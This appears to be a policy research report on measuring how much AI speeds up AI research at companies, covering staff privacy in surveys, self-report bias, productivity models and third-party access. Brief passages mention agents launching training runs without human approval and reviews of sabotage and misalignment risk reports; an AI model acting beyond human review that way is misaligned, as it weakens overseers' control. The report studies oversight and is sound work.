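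Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Anthropic had privately shown METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR was persuaded by evidence from outside the company, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed.

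## Protecting staff who are tracked or surveyed

Anthropic was able to follow up with five of the 16 people in its Opus 4.6 survey because it knew who had given each answer. Employees who know that their company can trace their answers may be reluctant to report that AI could do a junior colleague's job, or that nobody reads the agents' code any more. Protecting staff is fair to them and makes their answers more reliable.

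A manager who dislikes a survey answer could delay the respondent's promotion or give them duller work, even if the form has no names on it. If the results are split by team and seniority, and a team has only one junior researcher, everyone on the team knows which answers are that researcher's.

Telemetry can harm people even when nobody intends it. If a researcher's agents ran for two hours last week while most colleagues' agents ran for 200, the number could look like idleness in a performance review, even if the researcher spent the week working out why a training method fails. One of the fourteen proposed metrics, the spread of performance among researchers, depends on this kind of data. Chan and colleagues suggest estimating it from salaries, compute budgets or numbers of code changes, and warn that sharing salaries could create uncomfortable dynamics between employees.

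Staff also face a legal risk. Employees who have signed a confidentiality agreement may breach it by describing an unreleased model to an outside researcher, even if they are only answering the researcher's question.

### How monitoring affects people

The best evidence on workplace monitoring comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 separate samples of people. The table shows how strongly monitoring correlated with four outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1.

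| Outcome | Samples | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These correlations are small. In a study with equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers, a correlation of −0.10 would mean that if you picked one worker from each group at random, the monitored one would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

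Monitoring is often supposed to prevent counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting an employer's resources or working less than agreed. Monitored workers may misbehave more because they feel distrusted. But employers may also monitor more closely where staff already misbehave, and most studies in real workplaces can't separate the two explanations.

The link between monitoring and stress was stronger in real workplaces (0.16) than in laboratories (zero). This isn't surprising, since students in one laboratory study just put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. However, many of the workplace studies were in call centres, and half of all the studies date from 2009 or earlier. AI researchers might resent a tracker more than call-centre staff do, because they have far more freedom in their work, or they might barely notice it, because they are used to software that logs what they do.

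How an employer uses the data seems to matter more than whether it collects them. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 where workers had performance targets and −0.08 where they had none. The difference was clearer for feedback. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave workers feedback on their performance, and about zero when it didn't. The American economic research organisation Equitable Growth (2024) found that monitoring used to discipline workers was much more strongly linked to poor health and well-being than monitoring used to support them. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on digitally managed work, also concludes that workers react worse when monitoring signals distrust or punishment.

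A good explanation of the monitoring may not be enough. Siegel, König and Jörg (2025) surveyed more than 360 manual workers at 29 German organisations for *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*. Workers under more monitoring reported more stress, and the link was no weaker among those who thought the monitoring was there to help them or who had a say in decisions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found better attitudes among workers whose organisations monitored openly and less invasively. So a company that wants to track researchers' time should explain the tracker to them and track them as little as possible. For example, recording two random days a month would help more than recording every day and sending an email to reassure them.

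### Keeping research data away from managers

The most important protection is a written promise from the company not to use anything from the study in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. This also protects the data. If managers rewarded people for the hours their AI agents ran, some researchers would leave agents running overnight on pointless tasks, and the logs would make automation look faster than it was.

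Such a ban is easier to enforce for surveys than for telemetry. A company already keeps agent logs for billing and security, and a manager might have access to them even without a study. So the ban should also cover figures on individuals that the company calculates from its own logs using the study's methods.

Survey answers should go straight to the third party, because it is easier for the company to keep a promise about data it doesn't have. If the company invites people by code number, it holds the list linking codes to names and the third party holds the answers, so nobody can connect a name to an answer without both. The third party should delete the codes when it no longer needs them, but it has to keep them longer if the survey follows the same people for several years.

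If the company checks for nonresponse bias by comparing the agent use of people who answered the survey with that of people who didn't, it learns who took part. Under this arrangement, it could instead send the third party each person's agent hours, labeled by code number, and let the third party compare the groups. Full logs and screenshots are harder to share outside the company because they contain trade secrets.

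Comments need particular care because colleagues may recognise the writer from a turn of phrase or a story about a failed experiment. The third party can paraphrase comments and leave out details that only one person would know.

Taking part should be voluntary, and managers shouldn't learn who refused. It helps if the invitation comes from the third party rather than the head of research. Staff should also be able to take the survey but refuse the time tracker. But those who refuse may differ from those who take part, so the third party should publish how many refused.

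An ethics review, in which a committee independent of the project examines the plan, can catch problems that the researchers have missed. Universities routinely require one for research on people, but a company that surveys its own staff may not need one. A committee might ask, for example, what the outside researchers will do if a respondent describes a serious danger that the company is ignoring. If they might report it, respondents need to know that before they answer.

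### How averages expose individuals

Suppose a third party asks a team of 12 what share of their work AI does, and publishes an average of 40%. One person then leaves, and the third party publishes a new average of 35%, based on the same survey answers from the other 11. The original answers add up to 480 (12 × 40) and the remaining ones to 385 (11 × 35). A reader can subtract to find that the person who left answered 95%.

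A minimum group size of ten would not have prevented this, because both groups had at least ten people. The third party also needs a rule against publishing two figures for groups that differ by only a few people. Rounding both averages to the nearest five points would also help, because the missing answer could then be anything from about 38% to 100%.

Readers can also use subtraction to work out a figure that the third party has left out. Suppose a company has 60 researchers in three teams, and the third party reports that 33 of them have let an agent launch a training run without approval. It also reports 18 of the 30 in one team and 11 of the 25 in another, but leaves out the team of five because it is too small. Readers can work out that four of those five have done it, since 33 − 18 − 11 = 4. To hide this, the third party would have to leave out the total or another team's figure as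 well. Group size gives no protection when everyone gives the same answer, because if all 30 members of a team say yes, readers know what each of them said.

Grouping staff into broad categories makes individuals harder to identify. If a survey sorts 300 researchers by six teams, four levels of seniority and three lengths of service, the 72 groups average about four people each. With only two levels of seniority and no length of service, there are 12 groups averaging 25 people. Answers can also be grouped into broad bands, but METR's criticism of the Opus 4.6 survey shows that coarse answer options can make a result nearly useless. The third party can avoid this by collecting exact answers and publishing only how many fall into each band.

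### Randomised response

Staff may not want even the third party to know their answers to some sensitive questions, such as "In the past month, did you approve an agent's code without reading it?" Randomised response, which S. L. Warner first proposed in 1965, lets people answer without revealing what they did. In one version, each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

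A "yes" is then no proof of anything, because the coin may have produced it. But the third party can still estimate the share of the whole group. Suppose 40 of 100 people answer yes. About 50 people will have given a random answer, and about 25 of those will have said yes. That leaves 15 yeses from the 50 or so who answered truthfully, or 30%. In general, if *p* is the true share:

observed share of yes = ¼ + *p*/2, so *p* = 2 × (observed share − ¼)

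With an observed share of 40%, this gives 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30.

Randomised response makes the estimate less precise. If 100 people answered directly and 30% said yes, the standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. With randomised response it is 2 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 9.8 points, because the formula doubles any error in the observed share. The third party would need about 460 people to get it back to 4.6 points, which is more researchers than many AI companies have. In a team of ten, the standard error would be 31 points, and if only two of the ten said yes, the formula would give an impossible estimate of −10%.

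The coin flips don't fully protect staff. If 30% of staff have approved code unread, someone who answers yes has a 56% chance of having done so. Repeating the survey weakens the protection further. Over 12 monthly surveys with new coin flips each time, someone whose true answer is always yes will say yes about nine times, compared with about three times for someone whose true answer is always no. Staff should also use their own coins, since few would trust a random-number generator on a company laptop. Some will probably still answer no when the coin flips require a yes, which makes the estimate too low.

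### Differential privacy

Randomised response is a simple case of *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A method meets this standard if changing one person's data makes no possible result more than *e*^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses. A smaller ε means more privacy. In the coin example, someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability ¾, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability ¼. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

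More often, a trusted party collects the true answers and adds random noise to the published figures. The amount of noise depends on how much one person could change the result. In a team of 12 giving answers from 0% to 100%, one person can change the average by up to 8.3 points. With ε set to 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 12 points. The subtraction that exposed the person who left would give 95%, plus or minus about 200 points, which reveals almost nothing. But the team's true average of 40% could easily be published as 28% or 52%.

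For an average across all 400 researchers in a company, the same protection needs noise of only about a third of a point. The US standards agency NIST, which finalised guidelines on differential privacy in 2025, also warns that small groups may need more noise because they tend to stand out.

Publishing figures repeatedly increases the total privacy loss, which under the simplest accounting is the sum of their ε values. Keeping that total at 1 over a year of monthly averages requires 12 times as much noise in each average, or about 4 points for 400 researchers and 140 points for a team of 12. Differential privacy could therefore work well for figures on a whole company or industry, but for small teams it is usually better to publish nothing.

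### European rules

In the European Union, records of what an identifiable employee does at work are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company needs a legal basis for processing them, has to tell staff why it collects them, and may collect no more than that purpose requires. Replacing names with code numbers doesn't exempt the company while it can still link the codes to people. The GDPR also restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Using research data in performance reviews would usually conflict with this rule, so a ban on managerial use partly restates existing law.

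Consent is a weak legal basis for tracking employees. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people give it freely, and many employees would not feel free to refuse their employer. A company would therefore probably need another basis, such as a legitimate interest in the research, and could still let people opt out. It would generally also have to assess the risks to staff in writing before monitoring them systematically.

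Several European countries also have works councils, which represent employees within a company. Their rights vary, but employers often have to tell them about decisions in advance. Siegel and colleagues explain in their study of manual workers that employers in Germany must involve the works council when they introduce monitoring systems, and that the council can block certain changes. A council could therefore refuse a time tracker until the company agreed to keep the data from managers.

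### California's whistleblower law

Many leading AI companies are based in California, where a 2025 law, SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers from advanced AI. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing these employees for certain reports or making contracts that prevent such reports. The protection depends on who receives the report. As of January 2026, the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, lists the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and certain colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not outside researchers.

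Suppose an employee tells METR in a survey that the company launched a large training run on an agent's advice, with almost no human review. SB 53 does not stop the company from disciplining the employee for breach of confidentiality. If the employee takes the same information to the Attorney General, the law may protect them, but only under certain conditions:

- They must be a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
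- They must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules on transparency.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most answers about productivity or time use describe nothing close to this. It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the definition could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors have no protection under SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists their removal among legislators' changes to the bill.

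Employees outside the covered group have some protection under an older California law if they report suspected illegal acts to government agencies or to public bodies conducting an inquiry. SB 53 makes this law more useful by forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. For example, if a company publicly stated that people closely reviewed every large training run, an employee who knew this was false could report it to the Attorney General. An inflated figure for researcher productivity would probably not qualify.

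Even where the law applies, enforcement may be weak. LawAI notes that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, while a large developer has annual revenue of over $500 million. An employee can also sue, and once they show that their report probably contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, but LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who used it, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

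For ordinary survey answers, a contract can protect staff more than SB 53 does. Before the survey starts, the company can give every participant written permission to answer the agreed questions, and promise not to punish honest answers or try to identify respondents. The permission should list what remains off limits, such as the design of unreleased models, and should cover anyone who reveals slightly too much by mistake. A third party that recruits staff without the company's help can't offer any of this. It should avoid questions that people could answer only by revealing confidential information, and warn them that their confidentiality agreements still apply.

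## From answers and activity counts to an estimate of speed-up

Even honest survey answers and complete logs don't measure how fast a company's models are improving. A researcher who reports "I work twice as fast" is comparing a real week with an imagined one without AI. If the company adds that its engineers merge eight times more code than they used to, that is a count of lines. To estimate the speed-up in progress from either figure, a third party has to find out how accurate people's guesses are, how much of the job AI has changed, how valuable the extra output is, and how much limited compute slows progress.

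### How far people misjudge their own speed

METR's randomised trial from early 2025 is old by the standards of AI, but it is still the best test of self-reports. METR paid 16 open-source developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 bug fixes and features they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

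Other studies had counted submitted changes or lines of code, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip and then measuring how long it took.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
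| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. Taking 19% longer, as measured, means working at 0.84 times the normal speed, while taking 20% less time, as the developers estimated, would mean working at 1.25 times. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Because they recorded their own hours for each task, they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Productivity surveys ask people to make the same judgment.

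There is little basis for dividing today's survey answers by 1.5. METR wrote in its spring survey report that it knew of no other study that had compared estimates and measurements for the same people on the same scale. Only 44% of the 16 developers had used Cursor before the trial, and people who have worked with agents for a year may be better or worse at judging how much agents speed them up.

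The survey gave some hints that people still overestimate their gains. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could examine the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported lower gains than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the view that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may be less suited to AI.

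### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true gains were larger than estimated.

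One reason is that more developers refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. The trial therefore missed some of the people who expected the most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

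In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two, so all ten take 14.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10%.

The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The estimate of a 19% slowdown may therefore have been somewhat too pessimistic even for its time.

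The second trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models seem to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable.

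METR has considered assigning whole people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. Nobody could then hold back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. An AI company could more easily give a new model to a random half of its researchers two weeks early and time both groups on tasks they had listed beforehand. Nobody would have to give up AI, although the result would be the gain over the previous model rather than over no AI. If the company also asked everyone to estimate their own gain, it would learn how wrong its staff's self-reports tend to be.

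### From one task to the whole job

Even a perfectly measured task speed-up applies to only part of a researcher's job. Suppose that before AI, a share *f* of the working week went on tasks that AI now makes *s* times faster. Those tasks now take *f*/*s* of a week, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The same work therefore takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of a week, which gives:

researcher speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

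If AI makes half the work five times faster, then *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 5. A 40-hour week shrinks to 20 + 4 = 24 hours, and the speed-up is 40/24, or 1.67. Even if AI did that half instantly, the speed-up would be only 2, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, which is one sign of this limit.

*s* should account for all the time a person still spends on the task. If an agent writes a script in one minute but the researcher needs 12 minutes to explain the job and check the result, a task that used to take an hour is about five times faster, not 60.

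It is also easy to set *f* to a task's share of the working day with AI, when the formula needs its share of the time the same work would take without AI. In a note for METR (2026), Amy Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. Deng calculates a speed-up of 2.5, but the formula gives 1.6 if *s* is 4 and *f* is 0.5, coding's share of the present day. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, so coding would have been 80% of it. With *f* = 0.8, the formula also gives 2.5.

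*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) treats the difference between shares of time measured before and after AI as a central question. This difference matters for time-tracking software because a company that installs a tracker today measures only present shares. To estimate the earlier ones, it needs old calendars, surveys or a group that doesn't yet have the newest tools.

### When people change what they work on

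Without AI, Deng's researcher would probably never have done 16 hours of coding for every four hours of meetings. When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, and the formula no longer gives a single answer. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a note by METR (2026), shows this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day between documents and code changes.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
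| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per code change | 5 | 1 |
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes per day | 0.8 | 4 |

METR assumes that the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. Under this assumption, the engineer produces the most value by spending half the day on each, both before and after AI.

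There are now three different speed-ups. The old day's work, four documents and 0.8 code changes, would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight, which is 1.67 times as fast and matches what the formula gives with *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 5. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI instead of eight, which is 3 times as long. The value of a day's work has risen from √3.2 to √16, a factor of 2.24.

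The first figure is too low because it leaves out what the engineer gains by making more code changes now that each one takes less time. The second is too high because it counts four hours saved for every code change, including those the engineer would never have made by hand. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always lies between these two figures. One assumption is that people know how much AI helps them with each task and divide their time accordingly. The developers in the first trial didn't know this, so the rule may not hold for people like them.

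The overestimate has no upper limit. METR calls jobs "Cadillac tasks" if people take them on only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) describes how one of its authors used Claude Code to build personal apps that would once have taken months. He had done almost no such programming before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him.

The same reasoning can put rough limits on what such a task is worth. Suppose a researcher spends two hours on a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The dashboard is probably worth at least two hours of other work, since the researcher chose to build it, but less than 40, since nobody built it before. Counting it as 40 hours of extra work uses the top of that range.

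All methods that estimate how long finished work would have taken by hand have this bias. Deng used an AI model to make such estimates for 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff, and compared them with the time the staff had spent. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which Deng treats as a loose upper limit on the real gains. One person reviewed eight of their own code changes and found that about 47% of the estimated time was for work they wouldn't have done without AI. Staff who estimated their own time savings gave lower figures than the model's, so self-reports aren't always the most optimistic source.

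Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, using three AI models to estimate how long the changes would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days when one of 41 core contributors worked on the code, that contributor's work would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also treats the time saved as an upper limit. The models often disagreed about the scale of the work, and for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

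The gap between time saved and value added could be wide at AI companies. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guesses that in April, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic would have said their current work would take 3 to 20 times as long without AI. But it puts the real benefit at only about 1.6 times, meaning that the engineers would have been equally productive without AI if they had worked 1.6 times as fast at everything.

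A third party could narrow this gap by drawing a random sample of finished tasks from the logs. It could ask the people responsible whether they would have done each task without AI and, if not, the most time they would have been willing to spend on it. The second answer is still a guess, but it is about one specific task and puts an upper limit on that task's value.

### What eight times the code could mean

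Anthropic reported that code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used this activity count of merged code to argue that AI coding agents had probably more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard tool in economics for combining two inputs:

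research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people consider reasonable when asked. If researchers produce eight times as much code and no more of anything else, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The formula for a fixed set of tasks would give a speed-up of only 1.78 if half the work became eight times faster. The difference arises because researchers in Kwa's model still spend half their time coding after it becomes faster. Extra code remains worth having, although each additional line is worth less than the last. If they had wanted only as much code as before, the amount they merged wouldn't have risen.

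The Cobb-Douglas model fixes how easily code can replace other research work. Kwa therefore also tries a more general model, in which a number σ (sigma) describes how easily one can replace the other. When σ is low, extra code helps little unless the other work also increases.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
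| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The result hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of little use by itself, researchers would spend less time coding and have plenty of time for other work, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to have merged eight times as much. If code easily replaces other work, they would spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up in coding would explain the same increase.

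This stability is partly luck. In Kwa's approximation, the effect of σ on the result is proportional to −ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2, where *M* is the increase in code. That expression is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8.

The result is much more sensitive to β. The speed-up exceeds two only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time before AI, because 8^(1/3) = 2. The software developers in the survey described earlier estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code, or 53% including debugging and testing. The first share would give a speed-up of 1.8 and the second 3.0. AI researchers may divide their time differently, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as coding.

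Kwa also considers that AI may help less with important code than with routine code, which would lower the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also make code longer, which is a more serious problem. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by the central estimate, a factor of 1.83, the real increase is about 4.4 times and the researcher speed-up is between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or spend more time coding because agents have made it fun.

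On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

Others at METR disagree with parts of this. Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. Rush points out that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same function and about half the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. The Cobb-Douglas model would then give a researcher speed-up of 1.6. The result would also lose its coincidental stability, since varying σ from 0.5 to 2 would move it between about 1.7 and 1.5. Rush also questions which group of people the figure covers. Anthropic divides the code by the number of people who have contributed any in the past twelve months, so a change in who writes code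 can change the average.

Rush's objection seems right. Kwa shows that the choice of economic model matters little if the eightfold increase is real, but we can't tell from this argument how much of the increase is real. Anthropic could find out much of this from its own records. Engineers could take a random sample of AI-written changes and judge how many lines a person would have needed for each, and whether the change was worth writing. Data on how researchers divide their time would help in choosing a model. If they still spend the same share of their time coding as they did before AI, σ is probably close to 1.

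Anthropic notes that the code figure fits the fourfold gain in its Mythos poll. The poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value work. But Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and enthusiasm for coding with agents could inflate both numbers.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

A researcher who works faster with AI still has to wait for experiments to run. Suppose an experiment takes four days to prepare, five to run and one to analyse. If AI makes the researcher 2.5 times as fast, the five days of human work shrink to two, but the run still takes five. The cycle falls from ten days to seven, so research on that question goes only 1.43 times as fast. The researcher could start other experiments while waiting, but only if the company has spare chips.

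Redwood Research makes a rough estimate of the effect of limited compute by assuming that progress on algorithms, meaning better methods for building models, is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If staff become four times as productive and the compute for experiments stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which more productive staff don't speed up. Overall AI progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75, times as fast.

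Kwa's figure of about 1.8 for research and development at Anthropic uses the first of these steps but not the second. Applying both steps, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 would make AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and the choice of exponent changes the estimate a lot.

| Researcher speed-up | Progress with labour exponent 0.3 | With 0.55 | With 0.7 |
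|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's basic model) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll, taken literally) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

These are speed-ups from AI's help alone, whereas METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before covers every cause.

Researchers agree even less about how productive staff would have to become before progress doubled. Redwood Research's formula gives a researcher speed-up of 5.3, and Redwood thinks the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40 if the observed gain was the 4 from its poll. Redwood is very sceptical of the figure of 40 unless Anthropic means something looser by productivity. If a company's safety policy depends on whether AI has doubled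 the pace of progress, this disagreement matters more than any error in the survey.

Historical data haven't settled how well research labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got conflicting results from two versions of their model. In one, labour replaces compute easily, so a large number of capable agents could speed up progress even with a fixed supply of chips. In the second, each is of little use without more of the other, so most of the agents' extra work would be wasted.

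Besides compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, compute for training, and the compute that agents themselves need as possible limits. Running agents may leave less compute for experiments. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the chain. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

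Companies could learn more about the role of compute from changes in their own supply. When a company moves chips from one team to another, as OpenAI's security restrictions effectively did in August, it can compare how much research each team completes before and after. Giving some spare compute to teams chosen at random would be better still. Logs of how long experiments wait for machines would also help, since growing queues would suggest that researchers have started to submit experiments faster than the chips can run them.

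The last complication is that research tends to get harder as people find the easy improvements. Suppose each improvement to a company's algorithms takes 20% more work than the one before, and AI doubles the amount of work the company does each month. The next improvement arrives in half the time it would have taken without AI. But the improvement four after that takes slightly over twice as much work (1.2⁴ = 2.07), so it takes about as long as the next one would have taken without AI. Anyone who looked only at the company's models would then see no speed-up, even though progress would be half as fast without AI. Redwood Research's formula leaves out this effect because it describes the pace at a single moment.

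To measure diminishing returns, a company could train the same small model every quarter with its latest methods and record how much compute the model needs to reach a fixed score. Chan and colleagues already include the yearly fall in this compute among their metrics. If the company also recorded the staff hours, agent hours and experimental compute behind each quarter's gains, a third party could estimate how quickly improvements are getting harder to find. Small models may not benefit from the same methods as large ones, so the company should occasionally repeat the test at a larger scale.

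## How third parties get access, and what they may publish

A third party that wanted to measure diminishing returns at an AI company would need the company's quarterly figures for compute, staff hours and agent hours. Whether it gets them depends on its *access agreement*, the terms on which a company lets a third party see non-public material and publish about it. Some research needs no agreement. The table lists the main forms of access, starting with the one that reveals least.

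| Form of access | What the third party sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Released models and whatever the company has published | The third party |
| Interviews arranged without the company | What staff know and feel free to tell | The third party, though confidentiality agreements limit what staff can say |
| Joint papers by company staff and academics | Totals from internal logs | In practice the company, which owns the data |
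| Confidential document review | Unpublished drafts and some supporting evidence | The third party writes, but the company may redact or even veto |
| Work inside the company | Internal data, tools and staff | The third party writes, but the company may redact |

### Access without an agreement

Outsiders can learn more from public sources than it may seem. Kwa started from one published number, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and steepening curves to the history of four measures of AI capability, then checked which best predicted results that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models (models that work through a problem at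 length before answering). METR also runs its own tests on public models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Anyone can repeat this kind of work, and no company can stop its publication. But it covers only released models, so it detects an acceleration even later than a company's internal scores would, and it can't show the cause.

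Interviews that a third party arranges on its own can reveal causes. Epoch AI's interviews in 2024 and METR's spring survey were both arranged this way, and METR paid most of its respondents directly. The company can't edit the results, but it hasn't supplied records to check the answers against.

### Joint papers and document reviews

Joint papers draw on much better data. For their study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues could use OpenAI's logs, which no outsider could have collected. But OpenAI, the company under study, paid the two academics as contractors. This arrangement would be easier to trust if a university paid the academics and the company agreed in advance that they could publish whatever they found.

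In a confidential document review, a company lets a third party read an unredacted report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without redactions. It also told METR, but not the public, how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown from one model to the next. METR (2026) also had an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 for its review. A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the redactions mislead readers, but still sees mainly the case the company chose to make.

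The company may also control whether a review is published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still distort the public record, even if the published reviews are unaltered. If a company commissioned ten reviews and vetoed the three harshest, the public would see only the seven more favourable ones and would not know the others existed.

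### Working inside a company

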